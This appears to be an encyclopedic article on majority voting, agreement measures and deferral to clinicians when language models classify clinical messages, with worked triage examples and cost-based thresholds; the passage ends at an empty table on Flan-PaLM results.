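# Repeated sampling and deferral to clinicians in clinical classification by language models

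## How sampling, voting and deferral work

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues a passage one small piece at a time. An LLM clinical classifier is a large language model used to assign a clinical text or case to one of a fixed set of categories. It is given a written instruction (a prompt) and a patient's message or record, and it responds with the name of a category. The same model can give different answers to the same input, so users can ask several times and take the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency or majority voting. They can also use deferral, which means keeping the model's label when agreement among the answers is high and passing the case to a clinician when it is low.

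Voting and deferral often use the same set of answers, and their effects are easy to confuse. Voting can change the label the model returns, while deferral keeps that label and changes who makes the final decision on the case. Any gain from deferral therefore depends on the clinician as well as the model.

### One message from prompt to decision

In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) had six language models sort questions that patients had posted on a medical advice website into four categories: self-care, a routine visit, urgent review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency referral. The models had to choose the response each question called for, without having to make a diagnosis.

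Suppose that a patient writes about a four-day-old cut on the shin. The skin around it is warm and the redness is spreading, but the patient has no fever and asks whether antibiotic cream will be enough. The prompt contains the message, definitions of the four categories, some decision rules and perhaps a few solved examples (Zhou and Li tried none, four and twelve). Zhou and Li's labelling guideline lists warmth and spreading redness as signs of infection, which point to urgent review. Under the same guideline, annotators choose the higher level when two neighbouring levels both seem to fit. Software submits the same prompt in ten separate requests, so that no answer can influence another. Say that seven answers end in urgent review, two in a routine visit and one in self-care.

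Before anyone can count these votes, a program has to extract one label from each answer. This is mostly routine if the prompt specifies a fixed format. Zhou and Li found that at most 2.7% of a model's outputs matched none of the four labels. Answers in ordinary prose are harder to label because some don't choose a category. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), two other language models labeled the triage answers, using an extra code for answers that listed several possible urgencies and asked the patient for more information before choosing one. Of 60 answers from one model, both labeling models gave this code to the same four, and one gave it to a fifth.

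The outcome of a vote can depend on how unusable answers are handled. *Transect* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents in long tasks, defines agreement as a fraction of the usable votes only. If six of ten answers favour urgent review and two are unusable, that definition gives 6/8, or 0.75, whereas counting all ten gives 0.6. A system with a threshold of 0.7 would accept the label at 0.75 but defer to a clinician at 0.6. Zhou and Li took a cautious approach in their simulation, which compared the answers of two different models instead of repeated answers from one. They sent the message to a human if either model's output was invalid.

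In the shin example, all ten answers are usable. The most common label is urgent review, and its vote share, the fraction of samples that give the most common answer, is 0.7. The software compares this with a threshold fixed in advance, preferably using local cases whose correct labels are known (a threshold-setting set). If the threshold is 0.6, the software accepts the label and the message joins the urgent queue. If the threshold is 0.8, the message goes to a clinician, who decides which queue it belongs in. Deferral differs from the category "urgent review", although both involve a clinician, because a deferred message might turn out to need only self-care.

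The vote would have returned the same label if all ten answers had named urgent review. Majority voting keeps only the most common label and discards the disagreement among the answers, which deferral uses.

On a small scale, the procedure needs no special software. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, advise clinicians to submit the same prompt three to five times and look for a consensus. In their example, the model has to rate a 75-year-old woman with heart failure as having a low, moderate or high risk of readmission within 30 days. Four of five runs rate the risk as high, a vote share of 0.8. They take this as a reason for more confidence in the rating, but warn that a consensus may still reflect a bias in the model and that a clinician has to check it.

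### Why the same input gives different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Early draws affect later ones, so if one answer about the shin begins with the spreading redness and another with the absence of fever, the two may well end with different labels.

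Temperature is the setting that controls how far the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

If two possible tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 69% and 31% at 0.5, and about 55% and 45% at 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the more likely token approaches 100%. The vote share therefore depends on the temperature as well as on the case. Lowering the temperature usually makes the answers agree more without adding any information about the patient, so a threshold chosen at one temperature may not suit another.

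Outputs often still vary at a temperature of 0, although they should not. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attributes this to changing server load in an explanation quoted by Willison (2025). jmason.ie's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reproduces part of the company's article. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size changes with traffic. Batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how the results are rounded. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. This variation does not follow the model's probabilities, so it is a poor replacement for sampling at a higher temperature.

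Studies have used different numbers of samples and different temperatures. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the voting method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 answers at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, and suggested that 5 or 10 would bring most of the gain. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) took 20 answers per case. They used a temperature of 1 because three of their four models were reasoning models, which do not let the user change it. The restriction now applies to other products too. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting and two related ones that cut off unlikely tokens, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Users of such models can still choose the number of samples, which matters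 because a small number can make a case look unanimous by luck. If a model gives a certain label 70% of the time in the long run, five samples will all show that label in about 17% of trials.

Disagreement between samples can expose only some errors. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly names the G12C variant of the protein KRAS and sometimes incorrectly names the G12D variant. A wrong answer that changes between samples like this is an unstable error. Sampling can expose it, and voting can correct it if the right answer is more common. A stable error is a wrong answer that the model repeats on most or all samples, perhaps because the same mistake was common in its training data. It wins the vote and passes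 the threshold. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help when a model's outputs are systematically bad.

### Two measures of agreement

Vote share is the simplest measure, but it doesn't reflect how the losing votes are distributed. Han and colleagues illustrate this with two patterns of five answers to a question with five options, A to E. The two dissenting answers agree with each other in AAABB but differ in AAABC, yet both patterns have a vote share of 3/5, or 0.6.

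Answer entropy takes account of the whole spread. If pᵢ is the fraction of samples that give category i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

with a category that receives no votes adding nothing. It is zero when all samples agree and reaches its maximum, log₂ k, when the votes fall evenly over all k categories. Dividing by the maximum and subtracting from one gives a score that runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for full agreement:

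normalised entropy = 1 − H/log₂ k.

A high value means low entropy, despite the name. Han and colleagues call the same quantity relative entropy, which has a different meaning in information theory. For AAABB the entropy is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322, or about 0.97 bits. The maximum for five categories is 2.32 bits, so the score is 1 − 0.97/2.32, or about 0.58. For AAABC the entropy rises to about 1.37 bits and the score falls to about 0.41. The shin message, with 7, 2 and 1 votes over four possible categories, scores about 0.42.

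The formula counts every available category, including those that receive no votes. AAABB scores 0.58 with five categories but 0.51 with four, so an entropy threshold needs adjusting before it is used on a task with a different number of categories. Both measures also treat the categories as unordered. Three votes for emergency referral and two for urgent review give the same scores as three for emergency referral and two for self-care, although a triage nurse would find the second split much more worrying.

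### Measures of performance

In an invented example, a clinic has a language model label each of 100 messages ten times. The majority label is correct for 78 of the messages. The clinic tries three rules for accepting labels, and under each rule its clinicians correctly label 90% of the messages deferred to them.

| Rule | Labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Coverage | Selective error | System accuracy |
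|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every label | 100 | 22 | 100% | 22% | 78% |
| Accept if vote share is at least 0.8 | 70 | 7 | 70% | 10% | 90% |
| Accept only if all ten samples agree | 40 | 2 | 40% | 5% | 92% |

Coverage is the share of all cases whose model label the clinic accepts without review, which is 70 of 100 under the middle rule. Selective error is the error rate among accepted cases, in this example 7 of 70, or 10%, and selective accuracy is the remaining 90%. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define coverage and selective error formally. They pair the classifier f with a selection function g, which equals 1 for an accepted case and 0 for a rejected one. Coverage is the average value of g, and selective risk is the average of loss × g, divided by coverage. With a loss of 1 for each error, the middle rule has a selective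 risk of 0.07/0.70, or 10%, the same as its selective error.

System accuracy counts all 100 cases, including those that went to a clinician. Under the middle rule, the model supplies 63 correct labels and the clinicians 27, for a total of 90. Unlike selective error, system accuracy depends on how well the clinicians label the deferred messages. If they were right on only 15 of the 30, the same number as the model, selective error would still be 10%, but system accuracy would be 78%, what it was without deferral. In their simulation, Zhou and Li assumed that every message sent for review received the correct label, and they describe the result as an upper bound.

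Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and selective error, and plotting these pairs produces the risk-coverage curve. The table shows three points on this curve, with 22% error at full coverage, 10% at 70% and 5% at 40%. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the error-reject curve, which plots error against the share of cases rejected. Farquhar and colleagues plot accuracy on the most confident cases and use the area under that curve to summarise performance over many thresholds.

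The curve depends on how well the confidence score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, a property called discrimination. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. If three correct answers have vote shares of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, the correct answer ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A score with no information gives 0.5. Ties are frequent with few samples because few vote shares are possible. With five answers over four categories, the most common answer can only have a share of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

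Calibration is whether answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. Halving every vote share would ruin good calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers group answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. For example, if 60 answers have a vote share of 1.0 and an accuracy of 80%, and 40 have a vote share of 0.6 and an accuracy of 50%, the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16. Han and colleagues used ten fixed bins, but other choices can give somewhat different values for the same data.

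The Brier score, which does not use bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. An answer with a confidence of 0.8 contributes 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Both calibration and discrimination affect the score. Another version covers the probabilities of every category at once, and its figures are not comparable with those from the version Han and colleagues used, which scores only whether the chosen answer was correct.

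As defined here, none of these measures distinguishes dangerous errors from harmless ones. For triage, Zhou and Li therefore also report under-triage, the rate at which a model assigns a less urgent level than the correct one, and severe under-triage, the rate at which it does so by two or more levels. Labelling an emergency as urgent review counts as under-triage, but only a larger gap, such as labelling it a routine visit, counts as severe.

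### Where the ideas came from

The option of withholding a classification is much older than language models. C. K. Chow wrote about it in 1957, and his *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes an optimum rejection rule for pattern-recognition systems and a general relation between error and rejection rates. The rule rejects a case when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. Later work added a second reason to reject. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where more than one label is plausible, from novelty, where the case is unlike the training data. Disagreement among samples is a natural sign of ambiguity, but it is less clearly a sign of novelty, because a model can give consistent answers to a message unlike anything in its training data.

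El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the term selective classification for this field and studied which combinations of risk and coverage are achievable. One of their results covers a system that considers every classifier in a candidate set that fits the training examples perfectly, and rejects any new case on which these classifiers disagree. If one of the candidates is the true rule, the accepted labels are always correct, because the true rule is among the classifiers that agreed. A clinic that accepts a case only when all ten sampled answers agree uses a similar-looking procedure, but the guarantee does not apply, because the answers come from one model and there is no reason to assume that any of them follows the true rule.

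Self-consistency was developed for arithmetic and commonsense puzzles. Researchers had found that models do better on such problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. The standard practice was to generate a single answer by choosing the most likely token each time. Wang and colleagues instead sampled many chains of steps and took a majority vote over the final answers, hypothesizing that correct chains agree on an answer more often than faulty ones do. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability of its text did no better, at 74.1%.

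In the same paper, the gain was smaller when the model wrote only short equations instead of full sentences. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 6.5% in that test, which used a smaller model. Wang and colleagues attributed the smaller gain to the reduced room for variety. A prompt that asks for only a category name leaves even less room. They also found that the share of samples agreeing with the majority answer was closely related to accuracy, and proposed treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. Medical researchers soon used vote counts to decide when to withhold answers to examination questions.

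Counting votes requires a fixed set of possible answers. For free text, *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. Two answers go in the same group if a separate, smaller language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94 (in natural-logarithm units). Merging the two that name Paris gives 0.33, which better reflects the model's uncertainty.

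The original calculation of semantic entropy requires the probability of each answer, which many commercial models do not provide. Farquhar and colleagues added a discrete version that uses only the fraction of samples in each group, and found that it performed about as well. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, the standard version reached an average AUROC of 0.790 for separating right from wrong answers, against 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording. In a task with fixed categories, label extraction already groups the answers. For example, "see a doctor tomorrow" and "needs review within a day" both become urgent review. The discrete semantic entropy of a triage answer is therefore the same as its answer entropy, and can be computed from the label counts alone.

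## What theory predicts for accuracy, coverage and error

In the theory of repeated sampling, each case has its own probability p that one sampled answer is correct. This probability might be 0.98 for a plainly worded message and 0.05 for one that the model consistently misclassifies. For a given model, prompt and temperature, separate requests about one case are independent draws with the same p. The number of correct answers among five samples therefore follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in five tosses of a biased coin.

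### When voting helps

In a two-class task, a majority of five is correct when three, four or five of the answers are correct. There are ten ways to choose which three answers are correct, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five, so

accuracy of a five-vote majority = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

For p = 0.6, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.683. For p = 0.4, the probabilities of right and wrong answers are swapped, so the accuracy is 1 − 0.683, or 0.317. Voting therefore raises accuracy on cases where the right answer is more likely than the wrong one, and lowers it where the wrong answer is more likely.

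Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives an exact formula for the effect of two more votes. Going from 2k + 1 votes to 2k + 3 changes the accuracy on a case by

C(2k + 1, k + 1) × [p(1 − p)]ᵏ⁺¹ × (2p − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Only the last factor can be negative, so the direction depends entirely on whether p is above or below 0.5. For p = 0.6, going from one vote to three adds 4.8 percentage points and going from three to five adds another 3.5. The gains shrink because two extra votes can change the result only if the earlier vote was as close as possible.

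A set of cases usually contains both kinds, so overall accuracy can change direction as votes are added. In one of Liu's examples, 60% of cases have p = 0.8 and 40% have p = 0.3. Accuracy is 60% with one vote and 63% with five, but falls back towards 60% as the number of votes grows. It falls because accuracy on the cases at 0.8 soon approaches 100% and can rise little further, while accuracy on those at 0.3 is still dropping.

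As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often for each case, so accuracy approaches the share of cases on which that answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*.

With more than two categories, the right answer can win even when p is below 0.5. If a model chooses the right triage level 40% of the time and each of three wrong levels 20% of the time, a large vote will almost certainly be correct. The result depends on the margin, which is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most common wrong one. Li and Long (2026) state in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* that with m possible answers, b samples and a positive margin Δ, the vote is wrong with probability at most (m − 1) × exp(−bΔ²/2). When the margin is negative, extra samples make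 a wrong vote more likely.

When a model's wrong answers are scattered, its most common answer can be correct even if most of its attempts are wrong. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by a small language model at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was correct about 27% of the time, and the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, yet its most common answer was correct on 45%. However, mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, while a triage task with four levels has only three, so errors can scatter much less.

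The number of samples a majority vote needs grows with the inverse square of the right answer's lead. In a two-class task where each sample is right with probability 0.6, the right answer leads by 0.2 and needs about 40 votes to win 90% of the time. At a probability of 0.55, the lead is half as large and the right answer needs about 160 votes. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, prove a similar law for a procedure that keeps sampling until it can certify a label as the model's most common answer. They give emergency triage as a motivating use, but note that the certificate does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

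### A worked example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 two-class cases. On 700 clear cases the model has a p of 0.98, and on 200 ambiguous cases a p of 0.6. On the other 100, the misread cases, p is only 0.05, because the model nearly always gives the same wrong label. The clinic samples five answers for each case, with these average results:

| Cases | Number | p | One sample correct | Majority correct | All five correct | All five wrong |
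|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 0.98 | 686 | 699.9 | 632.7 | 0.0 |
| Ambiguous | 200 | 0.60 | 120 | 136.5 | 15.6 | 2.0 |
| Misread | 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 77.4 |
| All (before rounding) | 1,000 | | 811 | 836.6 | 648.3 | 79.4 |

Taking the majority of five samples per case instead of a single sample raises accuracy from 81.1% to 83.7%. Voting adds 16.5 correct labels among the ambiguous cases and 13.9 among the clear ones, but loses 4.9 among the misread ones. More samples would bring accuracy closer to 90% (25 votes give 86.9%) but never above it, because the vote on the misread cases converges to the wrong label.

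If the clinic accepts only unanimous votes, it accepts 728 labels, a coverage of about 73%. Of these, 648 are correct, so selective accuracy is 89.1%. The rule catches 61 of the 63 errors that the majority vote makes on ambiguous cases, but only 23 of its 100 errors on misread cases, so nearly all of the 79 remaining errors are stable. An error rate this high among unanimous votes is realistic. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) found that 13.4% of unanimous answers to a set of medical examination questions were wrong.

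If C is coverage, A is selective accuracy and H is the clinicians' accuracy on the deferred cases, then

system accuracy = C × A + (1 − C) × H.

If clinicians are right on 95% of the 272 deferred cases, the combined accuracy is 0.728 × 0.891 + 0.272 × 0.95, or about 90.7%. The next table varies the clinicians' accuracy and adds a looser rule that also accepts four-to-one votes.

| Labels accepted | Coverage | Selective accuracy | System accuracy, clinicians 95% correct | Clinicians 80% correct | Clinicians 60% correct |
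|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every majority label | 100% | 83.7% | 83.7% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| At least four of five agree | 88.0% | 86.9% | 87.9% | 86.1% | 83.7% |
| All five agree | 72.8% | 89.1% | 90.7% | 86.6% | 81.2% |

Under the unanimity rule, the majority label would have been right on 69.1% of the deferred cases. The gain from deferral is the deferred share multiplied by the clinicians' advantage in accuracy over the majority label, 0.272 × (0.95 − 0.691), or 7.0 percentage points. Voting added 2.6 points to the accuracy of a single sample. Even if clinicians made no mistakes, overall accuracy would be only 92.1%, because they would not see the 79 accepted errors.

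The 95% figure may also be too high. Of the 272 deferred cases, 182 are ambiguous, and clinicians may also disagree on messages where the model's samples disagree. If clinicians were right on 70% of the ambiguous cases and 95% of the rest, system accuracy would be 86.1%. A clinic therefore needs to know how accurate its staff are on deferred cases, which may be harder than their usual work.

### Correlated answers

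Average accuracy alone is a poor guide to the benefit of voting. If all 1,000 cases had a p of 0.811, a majority vote of five samples would be right 95.0% of the time. If the model were instead always right on 811 cases and always wrong on the other 189, voting would leave accuracy at 81.1%. The clinic's result of 83.7% is much closer to 81.1% than to 95.0%.

Assuming one p for every case causes an equally large error for unanimous votes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows that a unanimous vote of K independent advisers, each right with probability p, is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᴷ). For five answers and p = 0.811, this formula gives 99.9%, but unanimous votes in the example are right only 89.1% of the time.

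Answers to the same case are correlated because some cases are clear, some are ambiguous and some are misread. A correct answer suggests that the case is clear, so the next answer is likely to be correct too. The correlation ρ between the correctness of two answers to the same case is the variance of p across cases divided by μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average of p. In the example, ρ is 0.57. Bay and Yearick found values between 0.41 and 0.61 for two language models on two sets of mathematics problems. Differences in difficulty account for almost all of this correlation. When they compared five separate sampling sessions on the same problems, the correlation remaining within a problem was about 0.0007.

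Correlation limits how much repeated answers improve an estimate of the model's average accuracy. According to Bay and Yearick, n answers to one case are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the example, five answers are worth about 1.5, and no number of answers can be worth more than 1/ρ, or 1.8. To estimate its model's accuracy, a clinic should therefore label more cases instead of sampling the same ones again. For measuring the model's consistency, however, *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) favours increasing both the number of prompts and the number of calls per prompt, each roughly in proportion to the square root of the total number of calls.

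Two answers per case give some idea of whether voting will help. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, uses a set of two-class cases with known labels and counts how often both answers are right, both are wrong or only one is right. A majority vote of three answers is certain to beat a single answer if pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. In the clinic's example, 13.3% of pairs have one right answer and 12.3% have none, so the condition fails. Liu's bounds put the accuracy of a three-answer vote between 79.1% and 86.7%, and the true value is 82.9%. A clinic could therefore learn from two answers per case, before paying for more, that voting might help or hurt.

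Replacing repeated samples with answers from different models does not remove the problem, because models share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a majority of nine language models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates that a committee of unlimited size, made up of models that are each 80% accurate, would still have between 21% and 90% of a single model's error, given the correlations measured between models from different families.

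### When a review is worth its cost

The choice between accepting a label and deferring the case is a comparison of two expected costs. Let a wrong final label cost L and a clinician's review cost R. If the model's label is wrong with probability m and the clinician's decision would be wrong with probability h, accepting the label costs mL on average and deferring costs R + hL. Deferral is cheaper when

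m − h > R/L.

A case should go to a clinician when the model's error probability exceeds the clinician's by more than the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives this rule for a system that passes hard cases from one model to another that uses more compute. The same mathematics applies when a clinician replaces the second model.

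In the 1,000-case example, the label is wrong after 10.9% of 5–0 votes, 23.5% of 4–1 votes and 40.2% of 3–2 votes. If clinicians are wrong 5% of the time and an error costs ten times as much as a review, the clinic should defer whenever the model's error probability exceeds 15% (0.05 + 1/10), which means accepting only unanimous votes. If an error costs four times as much, the limit rises to 30% and only the 3–2 votes need review. If it costs twenty times as much, the limit falls to 10% and every case goes to a clinician, including those with unanimous votes.

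Chow's rule is the special case in which the reviewer never makes a mistake. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a version in which the review cost, as a fraction of the error cost, can vary between cases. This version sends a case to review when the probability of its most likely class is at most 1 minus that fraction. The clinic could use it to set a higher review cost for a long hospital record than for a short message. In a two-class task, a review that costs at least half as much as an error is never worthwhile under Chow's rule, because the more likely class always has a probability of at least 0.5. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) derives this limit from expected costs.

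Chow also showed that deferral has diminishing returns. According to *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold, so the first rejections remove the most errors. In the clinic's example, each 100 deferrals remove about 40 errors from the accepted labels when the votes are 3–2, 23 when they are 4–1 and 11 when they are 5–0.

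A threshold on the model's confidence alone does not account for how h varies between cases. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that such a threshold is still optimal if the second decision-maker is equally accurate on every case. It can fail if the second decision-maker is a specialist who does well on some kinds of case and poorly on others. It also wastes reviews on cases whose correct labels are unreliable, because nobody can do better than chance on them. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) likewise concludes that the best policy sets its threshold on the difference between the model's error and the human's on each case.

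Estimating that difference is hard. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that the component that decides when to defer needs probability estimates fine enough to identify the cases on which each party is better. This becomes impossible when people use information that the system cannot observe, such as a doctor's long acquaintance with a patient. Vote counts contain no information about the clinician, so a clinic that relies on them assumes that its staff are about equally accurate on all deferred cases, or at least that their advantage is largest where the model is least consistent.

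### Missed emergencies and false alarms

So far every error has had the same loss. In triage, missing an emergency is usually much worse than raising a false alarm, so the two labels need different thresholds. Suppose a review has a loss of 1, a false alarm a loss of 5 and a missed emergency a loss of 50, and assume for now that the reviewing clinician is always right. Let e be the probability that the case is an emergency.

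Accepting the label "not an emergency" has an expected loss of 50e, which is less than the loss from a review only if e is below 1/50, or 2%. Accepting "emergency" has an expected loss of 5(1 − e), which is less than the loss from a review only if 1 − e is below 1/5, or 20%. The clinic should therefore accept "not an emergency" only at a confidence above 98%, accept "emergency" only at a confidence above 80%, and send all other cases to a clinician.

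If both kinds of error had the same cost, the two limits on the score would be equally far from 0.5. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) puts them at c and 1 − c, where c is the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error. If c is 0.2, the limits are 0.2 and 0.8. With unequal error costs, the limits are no longer symmetric. *MOBA* (2019) describes the general form of such a rule, which sets two separate limits and rejects cases that score between them.

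Clinicians who make mistakes change the limits, and by different amounts. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for the case where rejection costs more for one class than for the other. They apply here if the expected cost of the clinician's own errors is added to the cost of the review. Let r₁ be the total cost of deferring a true emergency and r₀ the total cost of deferring any other case. The clinic should accept "not an emergency" when

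e < r₀ / (50 + r₀ − r₁),

and "emergency" when

1 − e < r₁ / (5 − r₀ + r₁).

If clinicians miss 5% of emergencies and raise false alarms on 5% of other cases, r₁ is 1 + 0.05 × 50, or 3.5, and r₀ is 1 + 0.05 × 5, or 1.25. The limit for accepting "not an emergency" rises only slightly, from 2% to 2.6%. The required confidence for accepting "emergency" falls from 80% to about 52%, because a reviewer may now downgrade a likely emergency.

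These limits apply to real probabilities, which vote shares only roughly approximate. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that earlier work found Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. A clinic can estimate the probabilities by measuring how often each vote pattern is wrong for each predicted label in its threshold-setting set. If the error rates in the worked example applied to both labels, and the clinicians were always right, the clinic could accept a 5–0 vote for "emergency", which is wrong 10.9% of the time. It would have to review every vote for "not an emergency", because even unanimous votes have an error rate far above the 2% limit.

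### How much a few votes can show

Five votes in a two-class task can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the clinic can choose only among the three operating points in the table above. To set coverage at 80%, it would need another way to rank cases with the same split. Ten votes allow six levels of agreement, and twenty allow eleven.

A small vote also gives an imprecise estimate of how consistent the model is. If a model gives a label with probability s, it gives that label five times in a row with probability s⁵, which is 5% when s is 0.55. A 5–0 vote is therefore compatible, at one-sided 95% confidence, with a label that the model would give only 55% of the time. This lower limit rises to 0.74 for a 10–0 vote and 0.86 for a 20–0 vote. For a 4–1 vote it is 0.34, so the winning label might not be the one the model usually gives. These limits come from the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard exact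 method for proportions. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) applies the same method to the error rate among accepted answers.

Experiments also show the effect of small samples on ranking. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), agreement between two samples separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.705 in mathematics, 0.666 in science and technical subjects, and 0.633 in the humanities. AUROC rose steadily up to eight samples, the most tested.

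Unanimity is harder to reach with more samples. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 independent advisers who are each 90% accurate, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time. In the clinic's example, requiring 20 matching answers instead of five raises selective accuracy from 89.1% to 92.9% but cuts coverage from 72.8% to 50.3%, because a third of the clear cases produce at least one answer that differs from the rest. Accepting cases with at least 18 matching answers out of 20 is more practical, giving 78.8% coverage and 88.3% selective accuracy.

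With a very large number of samples, the clinic could identify every ambiguous case and defer all 200. It would accept the 700 clear cases and the 100 misread ones, for a coverage of 80% and a selective accuracy of 87.5%. The clear and misread cases differ only slightly in consistency, since the model gives its usual label 98% of the time on clear cases and 95% of the time on misread ones. If both figures were 98%, the clinic could not distinguish the two groups with any number of samples or any threshold.

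### Why recalibration leaves the curve unchanged

In the example, vote shares of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 correspond to accuracies of 59.8%, 76.5% and 89.1%. If the clinic replaced each vote share with the matching accuracy, the expected calibration error would fall from 0.085 to zero. The clinic would still accept the same cases, with the same number of errors among them, because the cases with a vote share of at least 0.8 are exactly those with a recalibrated score of at least 0.765.

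Shen proves that applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves the risk-coverage curve and the AUROC unchanged. Such a function preserves the order of the scores, so thresholds on the new scale select the same groups of cases as thresholds on the old one. Coverage and selective error depend only on which cases are selected.

Recalibration is still useful for choosing a point on the curve. The cost rule compares an error probability with a limit such as 15%, and an uncorrected vote share of 1.0 would suggest an error probability of zero. But some recalibration methods can make the curve coarser. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function, which can give several different scores the same value. In Shen's tests on the confidence that small language models stated in words, it reduced the average number of distinct levels from 20.2 to 5.3. The clinic has only three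 levels to begin with, so merging two of them would remove one of its operating points.

Improving the curve requires ranking the cases better. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. The clinic's majority vote is right on 83.7% of cases, so an ideal score would make no errors at 72.8% coverage. Accepting only unanimous votes gives the same coverage with an error rate of 10.9%. Rabanser and Papernot found that only methods that use more information about each case improve the ranking meaningfully. The predicted label is a simple source of such information. If 4–1 votes for "emergency" turn out to be right more often than 5–0 votes for "not an emergency", recalibrating the two labels separately ranks those 4–1 votes above the 5–0 votes. No single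 increasing function of the vote share could do this.

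## Experiments on medical question sets

Examination questions have an official answer and a short list of options, so researchers can score thousands of repeated answers automatically. In these experiments, deferring some questions has fairly reliably raised accuracy on the rest. The effect of voting on accuracy has ranged from a gain of 15 percentage points to a small loss.

### The first large test

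Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, tried both methods on Flan-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For voting, they sampled 11 chains of reasoning per question. The preprint of the paper, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), compares the vote with two kinds of single answer:

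| Question set | One direct answer | One reasoned answer | Vote of 11 reasoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
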